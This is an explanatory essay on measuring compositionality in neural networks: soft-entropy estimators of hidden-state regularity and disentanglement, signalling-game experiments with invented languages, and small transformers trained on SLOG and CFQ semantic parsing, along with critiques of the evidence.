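1. Rescale each hidden state to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere.
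2. Scatter reference points over the same sphere at random, with every direction equally likely. Conklin's thesis generally uses 50 points, and Conklin and colleagues use 100.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the state and each reference point. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A function called softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to one.
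4. Average the weights over all the hidden states and compute the entropy of the result.

The weight that a state gives to reference point i is

w(i) = exp(cos(i)/ε) / Σ_j exp(cos(j)/ε)

where ε, the temperature, controls how sharply the nearest points dominate. Suppose there are two reference points, and a state has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to them. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. At 0.1 the nearer point gets more than 0.999, which is almost the same as putting the state in a bin.

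To calculate variation, researchers average the weights over the states with one label instead of over all states. They again get regularity by subtraction. For a whole model, Conklin and colleagues average the entropies of its layers. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same estimator outside language, on the encoder and decoder of a network that solves optimisation problems.

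Random reference points remove the dependence on axes. Rotating all the hidden states has the same effect as rotating the points the opposite way, and a rotated set of random points is as likely as the original set. The score for a particular draw of points may change slightly after a rotation, but the average over draws is the same for every orientation. In the example with words A and B, the four states are at right angles to one another before and after the rotation. With enough points and a low temperature, regularity is about 1 bit both times.

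To compare models of different widths, Conklin used a variant that cuts each vector into blocks of 32 dimensions and averages the entropy over the blocks. The blocks follow the axes, so a rotation that mixes dimensions from different blocks can still change the score. Based on tests with simulated data, Conklin expects breaking up dependencies in this way to have a small effect.

Conklin compared soft entropy with binning and a clustering method on samples from 1,000 random normal distributions, whose true entropy can be calculated from a formula. Binning tended to underestimate the entropy and clustering tended to overestimate it. Soft entropy was consistently more accurate than binning and was the most accurate of the three with only 100 samples, though clustering was slightly more accurate in spaces with many dimensions. Real hidden states form clumps, unlike samples from a single normal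 distribution. Conklin acknowledges that mixtures of several distributions would have been more realistic, but their entropy has no exact formula to check against.

The thesis also redefines disentanglement. It no longer compares each label with the rest, but calculates a single divergence for the whole set:

Disentanglement = [H(M) − Σ P(label) H(Y | label)] / H(label)

M is now the average of all the label distributions, weighted by frequency, and H(label) is the entropy of the labels. If every state has a label, M is the same as the overall distribution of states, and the numerator is ordinary mutual information. Regularity and disentanglement then differ only in how they weight the labels and what they divide by. For the four words in two bins, the new formula gives 1 bit divided by 2 bits, or 0.5, while the old one gave 0.459. These values are close, but disentanglement scores from the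 2024 paper and the thesis are on different scales.

### What soft entropy leaves out

Soft entropy rescales every state to length 1, so it cannot detect a distinction that a model marks only by a vector's length. Conklin and colleagues reply that comparing language vectors by angle is standard practice, and that some research finds their length mostly reflects word frequency. Many transformers also rescale a state before each layer reads it, so the original length may matter less than it seems. Using ordinary distances would preserve length, but researchers would first have to find which region the states occupy, and the method would need more than one pass through the data.

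Soft entropy has a more serious problem when all the hidden states point in roughly the same direction. If 20 is added to the first number in each of the four states of words A and B, the states remain as far apart as before, but their directions from the origin now differ by at most about six degrees. At the fixed temperature used in the thesis, all four would give nearly the same weights to the reference points, and the difference between the words would almost vanish. Binning would return exactly the same scores as before the shift, because the bins move with the data, although it does not handle rotations as well as soft entropy does. Subtracting the average state from every vector would correct for this shift, but the published procedure does not include that step.

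### Labels, samples and settings

Finer labels raise mutual information automatically. The pair "savings bank" tells a researcher at least as much about the hidden state of "bank" as the word alone does. Conklin and colleagues therefore separate what each extra word of context adds:

I(Z; word, previous word) = I(Z; word) + I(Z; previous word | word)

The last term is the information that the previous word adds once the current word is known. Dividing each term by H(Z) gives the share of the model's information that the term explains. The residual, which is the information left unexplained after the longest sequence of words, may be noise or may be structure that the chosen labels do not describe.

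Binning also underestimates variation for rare labels. A word pair that occurs only once has a single hidden state, which occupies one bin on each dimension, so its variation is 0 and it looks perfectly regular. The correction for small samples does not help, because (K − 1)/2n is also 0 when only one bin is occupied. For this reason, Conklin and colleagues stop at four-word sequences and treat even those estimates as less reliable. Their estimates for single words, pairs and triples stabilized by about 5,000 text samples.

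The measurements also depend on the choice of texts. Conklin and colleagues estimate entropy for a particular sample, not for everything the model could represent, so they use the same texts when they compare models. Mutual information was higher when they replaced general web pages with instruction data or exam questions, perhaps because those texts cover a narrower range. The changes over training followed the same pattern for all three kinds of text.

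Equal-width bins are especially sensitive to outliers. If 999 states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten bins give an entropy of 3.3 bits. Adding one state with the value 10 makes each bin ten times as wide, so nearly all the states fall into the first bin and the entropy drops to about 0.01 bits. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) avoids this by placing the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of distinct values. But if Conklin and Smith's procedure used such bins for each dimension and no two values were identical, every bin would be equally full, and information would be at its maximum however tightly the states were bunched.

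The number of bins can change the result even without outliers. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) compares estimates with 30, 100 and 256 bins for the same kinds of small network and finds that they depend heavily on the choice. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of such work, explains that estimated mutual information with the input is 0 if the bins are so wide that all the data fall into one, and the logarithm of the sample size if they are so narrow that every data point has its own. The review concludes that these estimates really describe geometry, such as how far the states have shrunk together or formed clusters. Conklin and Smith accept much the same point about their own measure. This is less of a drawback for the linguistic criteria, because whether a word's states form clusters is a question about geometry.

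In soft entropy, temperature takes over the role of bin width. The thesis used 0.01 throughout. But random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so all the similarities bunch around 0, and at a fixed temperature a wider model looks more evenly spread just because it is wider. Conklin and colleagues correct for this by setting

ε ≈ 1/√(2d log m)

for d dimensions and m reference points, with a natural logarithm. With 100 points, the temperature is about 0.03 for 128 dimensions and 0.005 for 4,096. In effect, each state then spreads its weight over about a hundredth of the sphere, whatever the number of dimensions.

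The number of reference points matters less than the number of bins. When Conklin and colleagues halved the reference points from 100 to 50, mutual information was slightly higher but followed the same pattern over training. However, the number of points limits how much information soft entropy can measure. The entropy of 100 weights cannot exceed 6.6 bits, but identifying one of 50,000 equally common tokens takes 15.6 bits. Even if a model kept every token perfectly distinct at every layer, soft entropy with 100 points would measure less than half of the information needed to identify a token.

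## Experiments with languages invented by neural networks

Researchers can avoid the risk of choosing the wrong labels by having networks invent a language for objects with known attributes. Most of these experiments use a signalling game, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. One network, the sender, receives an object such as a blue circle and produces a short string of symbols. A second network, the receiver, gets only the string and has to reconstruct the object. The symbols mean nothing at first. Training adjusts both networks to make correct reconstructions more likely, and they gradually develop a shared code. To test whether the code extends to new cases, researchers hold back some combinations of attributes from training. The networks might train on blue triangles and red circles but encounter blue circles only in the test, where the sender must compose a new message and the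 receiver must interpret it.

The messages are outputs made of discrete symbols, so these experiments give no direct evidence about hidden states. A sender could keep colour and shape apart internally and still mix them in its messages. Most of the networks are also small recurrent ones, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tried transformers as well but could not get them to play the game successfully. The game can, however, test whether a code has to be orderly to work for new combinations, as the linguistic standards assume.

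### Scoring a small lexicon

Researchers usually score such codes by topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, they count the attributes that differ and the single-symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these two counts. It is about 0 for a random code and at most 1.

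Chaabouni and colleagues added positional disentanglement, which they adapted from scores for factor disentanglement. It is high when each position in the message carries information about only one attribute:

Positional disentanglement = average over positions of [I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s)

Here s is the symbol in a given position, I is mutual information and H is entropy. Attribute a₁ has the highest mutual information with s, and a₂ has the second highest.

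Consider two invented codes that use r for red, b for blue, c for circle and s for square:

| Object | Fixed order | Free order |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | rc | rc |
| red square | rs | sr |
| blue circle | bc | cb |
| blue square | bs | bs |

In the fixed-order code, objects that differ in one attribute have messages one edit apart, and objects that differ in both have messages two edits apart, so topographic similarity is 1. Positional disentanglement is also 1, because the first position carries 1 bit about colour only and the second carries 1 bit about shape only.

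Anyone who knows the four letters can read the free-order code just as easily. But every pair of its messages is two edits apart, so edit distance cannot correlate with difference in meaning. Each position now carries 1 bit about colour and 1 bit about shape, so positional disentanglement is 0. The free-order code gets the maximum on a third score, from Chaabouni and colleagues, which is based only on how often each symbol occurs, regardless of order.

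### Generalisation without visible order

The objects in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The networks trained on 90 per cent of the combinations. They handled the remaining combinations almost perfectly when there were many possible objects, but failed on them when there were few, as with two attributes of ten values each.

The codes that generalised better did not look more compositional. The researchers found a significant correlation between accuracy on new combinations and any of the three scores in only four of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most settings had about ten runs, and with so few, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.8 to pass the threshold they used.

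The evidence is more convincing in one setting, where objects had two attributes of 100 values each and messages had three symbols. Among codes with over 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. Chaabouni and colleagues tested two of these codes by shuffling symbols between messages. In one, which scored 0.70 on positional disentanglement, the receiver could identify the first attribute from the third symbol alone 89 per cent of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol alone 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol resolved ambiguous cases, much as context does for the word "bank". In the other code, which scored 0.05, no single symbol let the receiver identify either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time. The receiver needed the whole message, but it still reconstructed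 over 99 per cent of the objects.

Still, 90 per cent of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement reached at least 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations. New receivers also learned the more compositional codes faster. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that compositionality is sufficient for generalisation, at least in its positional form, but not necessary.

### A harder test

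In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) objected that a random sample of held-out combinations is too easy a test. They used the same two attributes with 100 values each, but included the value 0 in only three training objects, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They then tested the networks on the other 196 objects that contain a 0. With a positional code, networks that have learned the symbol for 0 can combine it with any other value, but if that symbol depends on the other value in the object, three examples are of little use.

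The original networks scored 0 per cent on this test. A new design, with separate encoders and decoders and a modified form of attention, averaged 42 per cent over 20 runs. Runs clustered near 0, 50 or 100 per cent, depending on whether the networks had mastered the rare value in neither position, one position or both. Some codes that scored high for order failed, but no code that scored low on both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement passed. Auersperger and Pecina therefore reversed the earlier conclusion and called compositionality necessary but not sufficient.

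However, they had changed the networks as well as the test. In a separate experiment they gave each receiver a ready-made, regular code, and the original receiver still reached only 44 per cent accuracy on the rare value. The original networks also produced most of the low-scoring codes, so those codes may have failed because the receiver was weak rather than because they were irregular. Shrinking the original receiver's hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised its accuracy from 44 to 81 per cent, which fits the idea that limited capacity favours general rules.

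### Variation that hides compositionality

In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), reprinted in Conklin's thesis, Conklin and Smith argue that topographic similarity and positional disentanglement measure regularity, and that a code can be compositional without being fully regular. They score four kinds of variation from 0 to 1: synonymy (several forms for one meaning, like "loves" and "adores"), homonymy (one form for several meanings), word-order freedom (much greater in Basque than in English) and entanglement (as in "went", which combines "go" and the past tense in a single form).

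All four measures start from a table of how often each letter appears in each position for each part of a meaning. Synonymy, for example, is the entropy of the letters that express a given word, at the position where it is lowest, divided by the maximum possible entropy. If the first letter is always A when the subject is "Ollie", synonymy is 0. If it is A half the time and B the other half, and the other positions vary more, the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 4.7 for 26 letters, so synonymy is 0.21.

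The networks in this experiment described simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", with 25 possible subjects, verbs and objects, for 15,625 meanings in all. Messages had up to six letters. Conklin and Smith tested the networks on a random sample of unseen sentences and on a harder, out-of-distribution set, whose combinations differed systematically from those in training. They ran three sizes of network 20 times each and compared the codes with a perfectly regular one and a random one:

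| Code | Random test | Harder test | Mean variation | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hidden units | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 500 hidden units | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 800 hidden units | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Perfectly regular | – | – | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random | – | – | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

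The usual scores barely distinguish the largest networks' codes from random ones, yet these networks got four out of five sentences right on the harder test. Larger networks produced more variable codes, but size did not correlate significantly with accuracy on that test.

Conklin and Smith then tested how well each measure predicted accuracy on the harder set over successive blocks of 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Early in training, networks with more regular codes generalised much better, but this relationship later faded. They think a code has to become regular enough to generalise, after which further regularity makes little difference. The early correlation does not establish that regularity caused the improvement, because accuracy and regularity were both rising at that stage. No run had a mean variation below 0.43, so the experiment couldn't show whether an almost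 perfectly regular code would do better still.

Part of the disagreement with Chaabouni and colleagues is about definitions. Conklin and Smith count a code as compositional if it generalises, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues judge by the structure of the messages. On the first definition, any network that passes the generalisation test has a compositional code by definition, so the title of the 2023 paper follows from the accuracy figures alone. Both groups also found that regularity was a poor predictor of generalisation once training was complete, which is a more informative result.

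Galke and Raviv draw a stronger conclusion from the 2023 paper. They write that compositional structure helps generalisation once variation is accounted for, and that there was probably never a real mismatch between networks and people. But Conklin and Smith's own measures, which account for variation, also stopped predicting generalisation late in training.

### Looking for the hidden order

Later work has looked more directly for structure that the usual scores miss. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm that extracts the meaningful pieces of an invented language. It finds the message fragment and meaning fragment with the highest mutual information, removes them from the data wherever they occur together, and repeats.

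In the five codes they analysed, the average piece expressed between 1.0 and 1.6 basic meanings, so most pieces seem to stand for one thing. In the code with the lowest topographic similarity, 0.04, pieces had almost exactly one meaning each. That code also had the most synonymy, equivalent to about eight equally common forms per meaning. Conklin and Smith's account predicts this, but five codes are a small sample, and some of the 1,124 pieces in that code's inventory may be chance associations. All five codes had more synonymy than ambiguity. Boldt and Mortensen point out that training penalises an ambiguous message but not a redundant one.

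Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, studied fusion, where one piece expresses several grammatical properties. The Spanish ending *-amos*, for example, marks first person, plural and present tense together. They built artificial codes and measured how long a network took to learn each one:

| Artificial code | Topographic similarity | Epochs to learn |
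|---|---|---|
| Pieces joined end to end | 0.63 | 5 |
| Pieces interleaved, as in "sang" | 0.62 | 5 |
| Attributes fused | 0.24 | 29 |
| Random | 0.00 | over 100 |

The fused code follows a rule and networks can learn it, but its topographic similarity is low and learning it takes six times as long. Low topographic similarity can therefore indicate that a code is slower to learn, even when the code is compositional.

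Gilberti and colleagues also had networks invent codes for 42 verb roots combined with two small grammatical attributes, comparable to tense and person. In six of eight runs, the networks fused the grammatical attributes with each other more than with the root. Natural languages have the same tendency, which is why forms like "went" are rare. But only one of the invented codes reached the range of topographic similarity found in Spanish and Arabic verbs. Those languages also have fusion and irregular forms, so such variation may not explain the whole gap between invented codes and human language.

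Conklin and Smith's measures have not always been informative in other studies. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) applied all four to codes for images and found no clear trend across two datasets, apart from a small drop in entanglement under one training method.

Language models can invent codes as well. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) paired two models from different companies and left their parameters fixed. An optimiser rewrote each model's prompt according to its successes and failures. The objects were strings of letters, and the messages were strings made from two symbols. When messages were long enough to give each letter its own block of symbols, the models developed a code that did this, and it also worked for new objects.

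In a second game, each object had three attributes, which were letters with six possible values each, and the message had eight binary symbols. Giving each attribute its own block of symbols would take nine. In some runs, after the researchers had adjusted the set-up, the models found a code that treats the whole object as a number. One such code converts the values 2, 0, 5 to 2 × 36 + 0 × 6 + 5 = 77, which is 01001101 in binary. Changing the middle value to 1 gives 83, or 01010011, which alters four of the eight symbols. The rule works exactly for every possible object, but the code would score lower on positional disentanglement because several symbols depend on more than one attribute. Language models have read about binary numbers, so their success is not evidence of what networks would invent without human text. The code does show that a language can be fully systematic without giving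 each attribute its own place in the message.

### People and networks learning the same languages

In signalling games, order arises by chance and researchers then check whether it helped. They can instead choose the language and test how well learners acquire it. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) used ten artificial languages that groups of people had created in an earlier experiment. Each language had 23 labels for shapes moving in different directions, and the languages' topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. The learners were 100 people, 1,000 small recurrent networks and GPT-3.5, a large language model that received the labels in its prompt.

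All three kinds of learner extended the more structured languages to new scenes more systematically, and their answers were more alike. For one new scene in a highly structured language, a person wrote "smut-tkk", a recurrent network "smut-tk" and GPT-3.5 "smut-ttk". In a language with little structure, their answers for another scene were "kokoke", "seefe" and "tik-tik".

The result for new scenes follows partly from how generalisation was measured. Galke and colleagues scored systematic generalisation by correlating differences in meaning with differences in labels, much as topographic similarity does, and a language without structure has no pattern to extend. Memorisation is a fairer comparison because every label can be marked right or wrong. The recurrent networks learned structured languages faster and more accurately, but this advantage shrank with training, as in Conklin and Smith's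 experiment, and the networks eventually learned all ten languages well.

An advantage in learning can accumulate when learners teach one another. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, analysed this mathematically for networks without nonlinear steps. Each network learns from the previous one's outputs but stops training before it has learned everything. A network with a single layer of weights learns all patterns at once, so each generation loses a little of every pattern until nothing is left. Deeper networks keep the patterns that are easier to learn and lose the others, which can leave a compositional code, but only after repeated transmission.

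Which features of a language survive also depends on who is learning it. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) started with random labels such as "watopo" for 27 pictures. Pairs of people, pairs of language models (Llama 3 70B) and mixed pairs then used the labels to communicate. All three kinds of pair developed workable vocabularies. The models' languages had less variation than the human ones but more often used the same label for different pictures, so the lower variation may come partly from lost distinctions. The mixed pairs produced languages closer to the human ones.

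## Small transformers trained to turn sentences into formal meanings

Researchers usually study only the messages that networks exchange in signalling games, but Conklin and Smith (2024) measured hidden states directly. They trained small transformers from scratch on semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal statement of its meaning. They chose two datasets whose test sentences combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways, because regular structure should help most with such sentences.

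### The models and the two tasks

Each model has a two-layer encoder that turns the sentence into hidden states and a one-layer decoder that uses those states to write out the formal meaning. Conklin and Smith measured only the encoder's states. They compared models with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, training each size ten times from different random starting points.

The first dataset comes from Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*. It pairs computer-generated English sentences with logical formulas. "Emma saw the dog that Max held" becomes:

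`*dog(x3); see.agent(x1, Emma) ∧ see.theme(x1, x3) ∧ dog.nmod(x3, x6) ∧ hold.agent(x6, Max) ∧ hold.theme(x6, x3)`

The numbers are word positions counted from zero, so x3 is the dog, x1 the seeing and x6 the holding. The star stands for "the", and "nmod" links the dog to the clause that describes it. The dog appears as the "theme" of both verbs because Emma saw it and Max held it.

In SLOG's 32,755 training examples, clauses like "that Max held" describe the object of a sentence or a standalone noun phrase. In the test, they can describe the subject, as in "The dog that Max saw ran". SLOG covers 17 such changes between training and test, including deeper nesting and new types of question, with 1,000 test sentences for each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) still describes SLOG as the standard test of structural generalization.

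The second dataset, CFQ, comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. It pairs questions, many of them about films, with database queries. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 replaces a name, becomes:

`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

Keysers and colleagues divided the data so that the building blocks are about equally common in training and testing but the combinations differ as much as possible. For example, a model might be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Their transformer answered 98.5 per cent of questions correctly when they split the data at random, but averaged 17.9 per cent on three splits of this kind. Conklin and Smith report results for the hardest of the three, MCD2, which has about 96,000 training questions.

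Both datasets largely avoid ambiguity by design, so the study cannot show whether the senses of a word like "bank" form clusters. It can test the other two criteria: whether a word's contexts are separable, and whether words and grammatical categories have predictable hidden states.

### Words first, word pairs later

Conklin and Smith applied their measures to words, parts of speech and word pairs. They found two phases of training, which they describe for the medium-sized model trained on CFQ.

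Between training steps 100 and 1,000, regularity and disentanglement rose for words and parts of speech but fell for word pairs, as a word's state came to depend less on the neighbouring word. The model had almost mastered its training data by the end of this phase.

After step 1,000 the trend slowly reversed. For example, the states of "film" in "film editor" and "film producer" would move into separate clusters. This makes a word's state harder to predict from the word alone, but easier to predict from the word and its neighbour together. Information also fell gradually, a sign of compression. Accuracy on the hard test questions began to rise only about 10,000 steps after the model had mastered the training data.

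These were the medium model's average scores at the end of training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Part of speech | Word | Word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOG: variation | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| SLOG: regularity | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| SLOG: disentanglement | 0.148 | 0.353 | 0.373 |
| CFQ: variation | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.837 |
| CFQ: regularity | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| CFQ: disentanglement | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.241 |

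Information was 0.957 on SLOG and 0.953 on CFQ. The paper's formula for regularity subtracts variation from information, which would give 0.953 − 0.837 = 0.116 for word pairs on CFQ. The published figure is 0.063, which instead matches the variation of words minus the variation of word pairs (0.900 − 0.837). The SLOG figure fits the same calculation to within rounding. The published regularity of word pairs therefore seems to measure what the neighbouring word adds once the word itself is known, which removes the automatic advantage of finer labels.

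On this interpretation, a word and its neighbour together account for about 12 per cent of the entropy on CFQ and 21 per cent on SLOG. The rest may come from more distant words, the word's position in the sentence or noise.

Other researchers have also found that generalisation arrives late in training. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained transformers on COGS, the dataset that SLOG extends. In the original COGS experiments, training stopped soon after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, and the models reached 35 per cent on the hard test. Longer training alone raised this to 65 per cent, and a few further adjustments raised it to 81 per cent.

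*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the same delay on tasks such as turning statements into questions. Earlier studies had reported accuracies below 20 per cent on new sentence structures, but longer training raised the average to 80 per cent. The delay is therefore well established, but it is less certain that the separation of word pairs explains it. Conklin notes in the thesis that accuracy began to rise at about the same time as word-pair regularity and disentanglement, but also that disentanglement was then increasing for all three kinds of label.

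### Does training favour structure?

To find out whether training itself selects for structure, Conklin and Smith trained the medium model 100 times on SLOG. At each step, they correlated the runs' structure scores with their loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Between steps 100 and 200, runs with lower loss scored higher on all four word-level measures, including variation. From steps 280 to 600, runs with lower loss had more regularity and disentanglement but less variation. After that, none of the measures correlated consistently with loss.

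The strongest correlation was −0.71, for the disentanglement of parts of speech. The correlation for the disentanglement of words was −0.58 at its strongest and weakened sooner. Conklin and Smith conclude that training favours disentangling parts of speech more strongly than disentangling words.

With 100 runs, these correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could arise simply because some runs learn faster than others. At step 300, a faster run will have a lower loss and also more of anything that grows early in training, whether or not it helps reduce the loss. A stronger test would check whether runs with more structure at a given step improve faster afterwards.

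### Ten runs on CFQ

The evidence that structure predicts generalisation comes from the ten runs of the medium model on CFQ. At the last step of training, runs with higher word-pair disentanglement were more accurate on the hard test (r = 0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for word-pair regularity was similar but fell just short of significance (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). Conklin and Smith suggest that when a word's contexts form tight, separate clusters, the decoder can interpret the word more easily in a new context.

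With only ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first correlation is about 0.03 to 0.91 by the standard formula, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. The second correlation adds little independent support, since both measures rise when the clusters for word pairs become tighter.

Conklin and Smith computed several measures and say they report those with the clearest effect on performance. Information is the same for every kind of label, but the other three measures vary with the label, so there are ten possible correlations. If none of them were related to accuracy and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p at or below 0.04 would be about one in three. The real chance is probably lower because the measures overlap, but neither result would be significant after a correction for ten tests.

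The accuracies being compared were also very similar. The average was 7.6 per cent, and its published confidence interval implies that individual runs typically differed from it by only about 0.6 percentage points, or around 70 questions on a test of about 12,000. The correlation could still reflect something real, but it concerns only small differences among ten models that all performed poorly. The 100 runs on SLOG would have allowed a much better test, but the paper uses them only for the correlations with training loss.

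### Larger models keep words less separate

The comparison of model sizes is a problem for the simplest version of the linguistic standards. Larger models were more accurate on both hard tests, but their representations of words and parts of speech were less regular and less disentangled. Only word pairs were better separated in the larger models. Ranking the three sizes by how well they separate different words would therefore give the wrong order for accuracy.

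Part of this may come from averaging over dimensions, which lowers a wider model's scores if it uses no more dimensions than a narrower one to distinguish words. Averaging would also lower the scores for word pairs, so it cannot explain why those were higher in larger models. The better separation of word pairs is therefore the more reliable of the two findings.

It is still hard to tell whether that separation helps, because it increased with model size, and larger models may be more accurate for other reasons. Murty and colleagues (2023) partly avoid this problem. They trained models with 2 to 10 layers, and those of intermediate depth generalised best. The best depth also scored highest on a linguistically motivated measure of how closely a model's processing resembles a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. Two other measures, the size of the model's weights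 and how narrowly it focuses its attention, did not identify the best depth. This is better evidence for a link between linguistic structure and generalisation, because the structure predicted performance where size alone did not.

### The Morse-code explanation

Larger models also compressed their states more, which is surprising if compression is a response to limited capacity. Conklin and Smith's explanation starts from a 2017 observation by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby that, once a network's loss stops falling, its updates behave almost like random nudges. A model has to keep its states usable despite these nudges, or its loss will rise again.

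Conklin and Smith compare the problem to sending a message over a poor telegraph line. With a 26-letter alphabet, each letter takes one symbol, but the operator has to distinguish 26 signals. A code with two symbols needs up to five per letter, which makes the message longer but each symbol much harder to mistake. Morse code works roughly this way. Each dimension of a hidden state counts as one symbol, so a model with more dimensions can send longer messages and use fewer distinct values on each dimension.

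This would make the result less paradoxical, since a larger model can compress each dimension more and still store more information in total.

The analogy has weaknesses as an explanation. Lack of room doesn't explain why the smaller models compress less, because even the smallest could use a code with two values per dimension. Its 64 dimensions would allow about 10^19 states, far more than the number of words in either training set. A defender could reply that larger models use their extra dimensions for redundancy, like an operator who sends each word twice.

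The medium model's states also look very little like Morse code. A model that used only two of ten bins equally would have an information score of 0.30. The medium model scored 0.953, equivalent to using about nine of the ten bins evenly. The largest model compressed more, but the general trend could be a slight unevenness in the states rather than a move towards a small alphabet.

Most importantly, Conklin and Smith infer resistance to noise from the compression and the timing. A direct test of the explanation would be to add noise to the hidden states of small and large models and compare the damage to the output, but they do not report one.

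### Word pairs as a stand-in for context

Conklin describes word pairs as a proxy for context, but it is a narrow one because each pair covers only adjacent words. In "The dog that Max saw ran", the word before "ran" is "saw", but the model has to connect "ran" with "dog", four words earlier. Li and colleagues found that transformers often fail to make such connections. Given "A cat on the mat froze", their models often treated the mat as the thing that froze. A distinct cluster for "mat froze" would not correct that mistake and might encourage it.

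Low accuracy on the hard tests is normal for this kind of model. On SLOG, Conklin and Smith's medium model averaged 27.8 per cent, and the transformer that Li and colleagues trained from scratch scored 27.1 per cent. On the CFQ split, Csordás and colleagues reached only about 10 per cent, even with the methods that had helped greatly on COGS.

The SLOG average also combines near-perfect results with complete failures. Li and colleagues' transformer scored 97 per cent on questions such as "Who froze?" but 0 per cent when a phrase or clause described the subject. If Conklin and Smith's models behaved similarly, their average mostly reflects the easier changes, and we can learn little from the structure of their hidden states about how a model could succeed at the harder ones.

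A measure based on whole phrases might capture more of the relevant context. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022), Murty, Sharma and colleagues compared a phrase's hidden states in a full sentence with the states the model computes without access to the surrounding words. Their method divides each sentence into nested phrases so as to make these differences as small as possible. A model scores highly if the differences are much smaller than for random divisions.

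This is compatible with Conklin and Smith's finding that states come to depend more on context. Word-pair regularity is high when "film" has a similar state every time it occurs in "film editor", whatever else is in the sentence. States therefore score well on both measures when they depend on nearby words and not on distant ones. The measures differ in that a phrase can have any length, while a word pair such as "mat froze" can straddle two phrases.

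On two of three datasets, the tree-based scores for small encoder-decoder transformers predicted generalisation to new combinations better than accuracy on familiar combinations did. This support is modest, but it comes from a different measure and a different research group.

### What transfers

The 2024 study supports the descriptive reading of transfer well. Regularities for words and grammatical categories form early in training, and the contexts of a word later become more distinct. The evidence for the predictive reading is much weaker, since it comes from ten similar runs and a comparison of three model sizes that also differ in many other ways. Conklin and Smith did not test the causal reading, because they never altered a hidden state to see whether the output changed.

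If the size result holds up, it also changes which standard should be applied to language models. The small transformers whose word representations varied with context in an orderly way generalised better, so a standard that strictly required each word to be represented the same way in every context would have favoured the weakest model.

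## Whether separating the factors of the data helps a network generalise

Conklin and Smith measured how well a model keeps different words apart. Machine-learning researchers have studied factor disentanglement for longer. In a disentangled representation, each property of the data has its own part. They expected disentanglement to help on tests like SLOG and CFQ, where familiar parts appear in new combinations.

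Separating the factors should help a network generalise because it leaves less to learn. Objects with three properties and ten values for each come in 1,000 combinations. A network that memorises combinations has 1,000 things to learn, while a network with separate parts for shape, colour and position has only 30. If the second network was trained on red circles and green squares, a red square puts its colour and shape parts into familiar states, and only the pairing is new.

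As in the signalling games, experiments test this by leaving some pairings out of the training data. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) withheld red squares in one version, squares on one side of the image in another, and large objects on that side in a third.

### Early results

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data or the model. Suppose, for example, that a dot's horizontal and vertical positions vary independently and follow the same bell curve, so that many dots form a round cloud. The positions along the two diagonals then also vary independently and follow that curve. A network that encodes the diagonals fits the data exactly as well as one that encodes horizontal and vertical position, however much data there is. Labels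 or a built-in preference for one solution could make it possible to choose between them. The proof does not show that separated factors are unattainable or useless.

Milton Montero and colleagues found in 2021 and 2022 that models with high disentanglement scores often failed on combinations of factors withheld from training. Zhenlin Xu, Marc Niethammer and Colin Raffel also found in 2022 that well-separated representations did not reliably generalise better.

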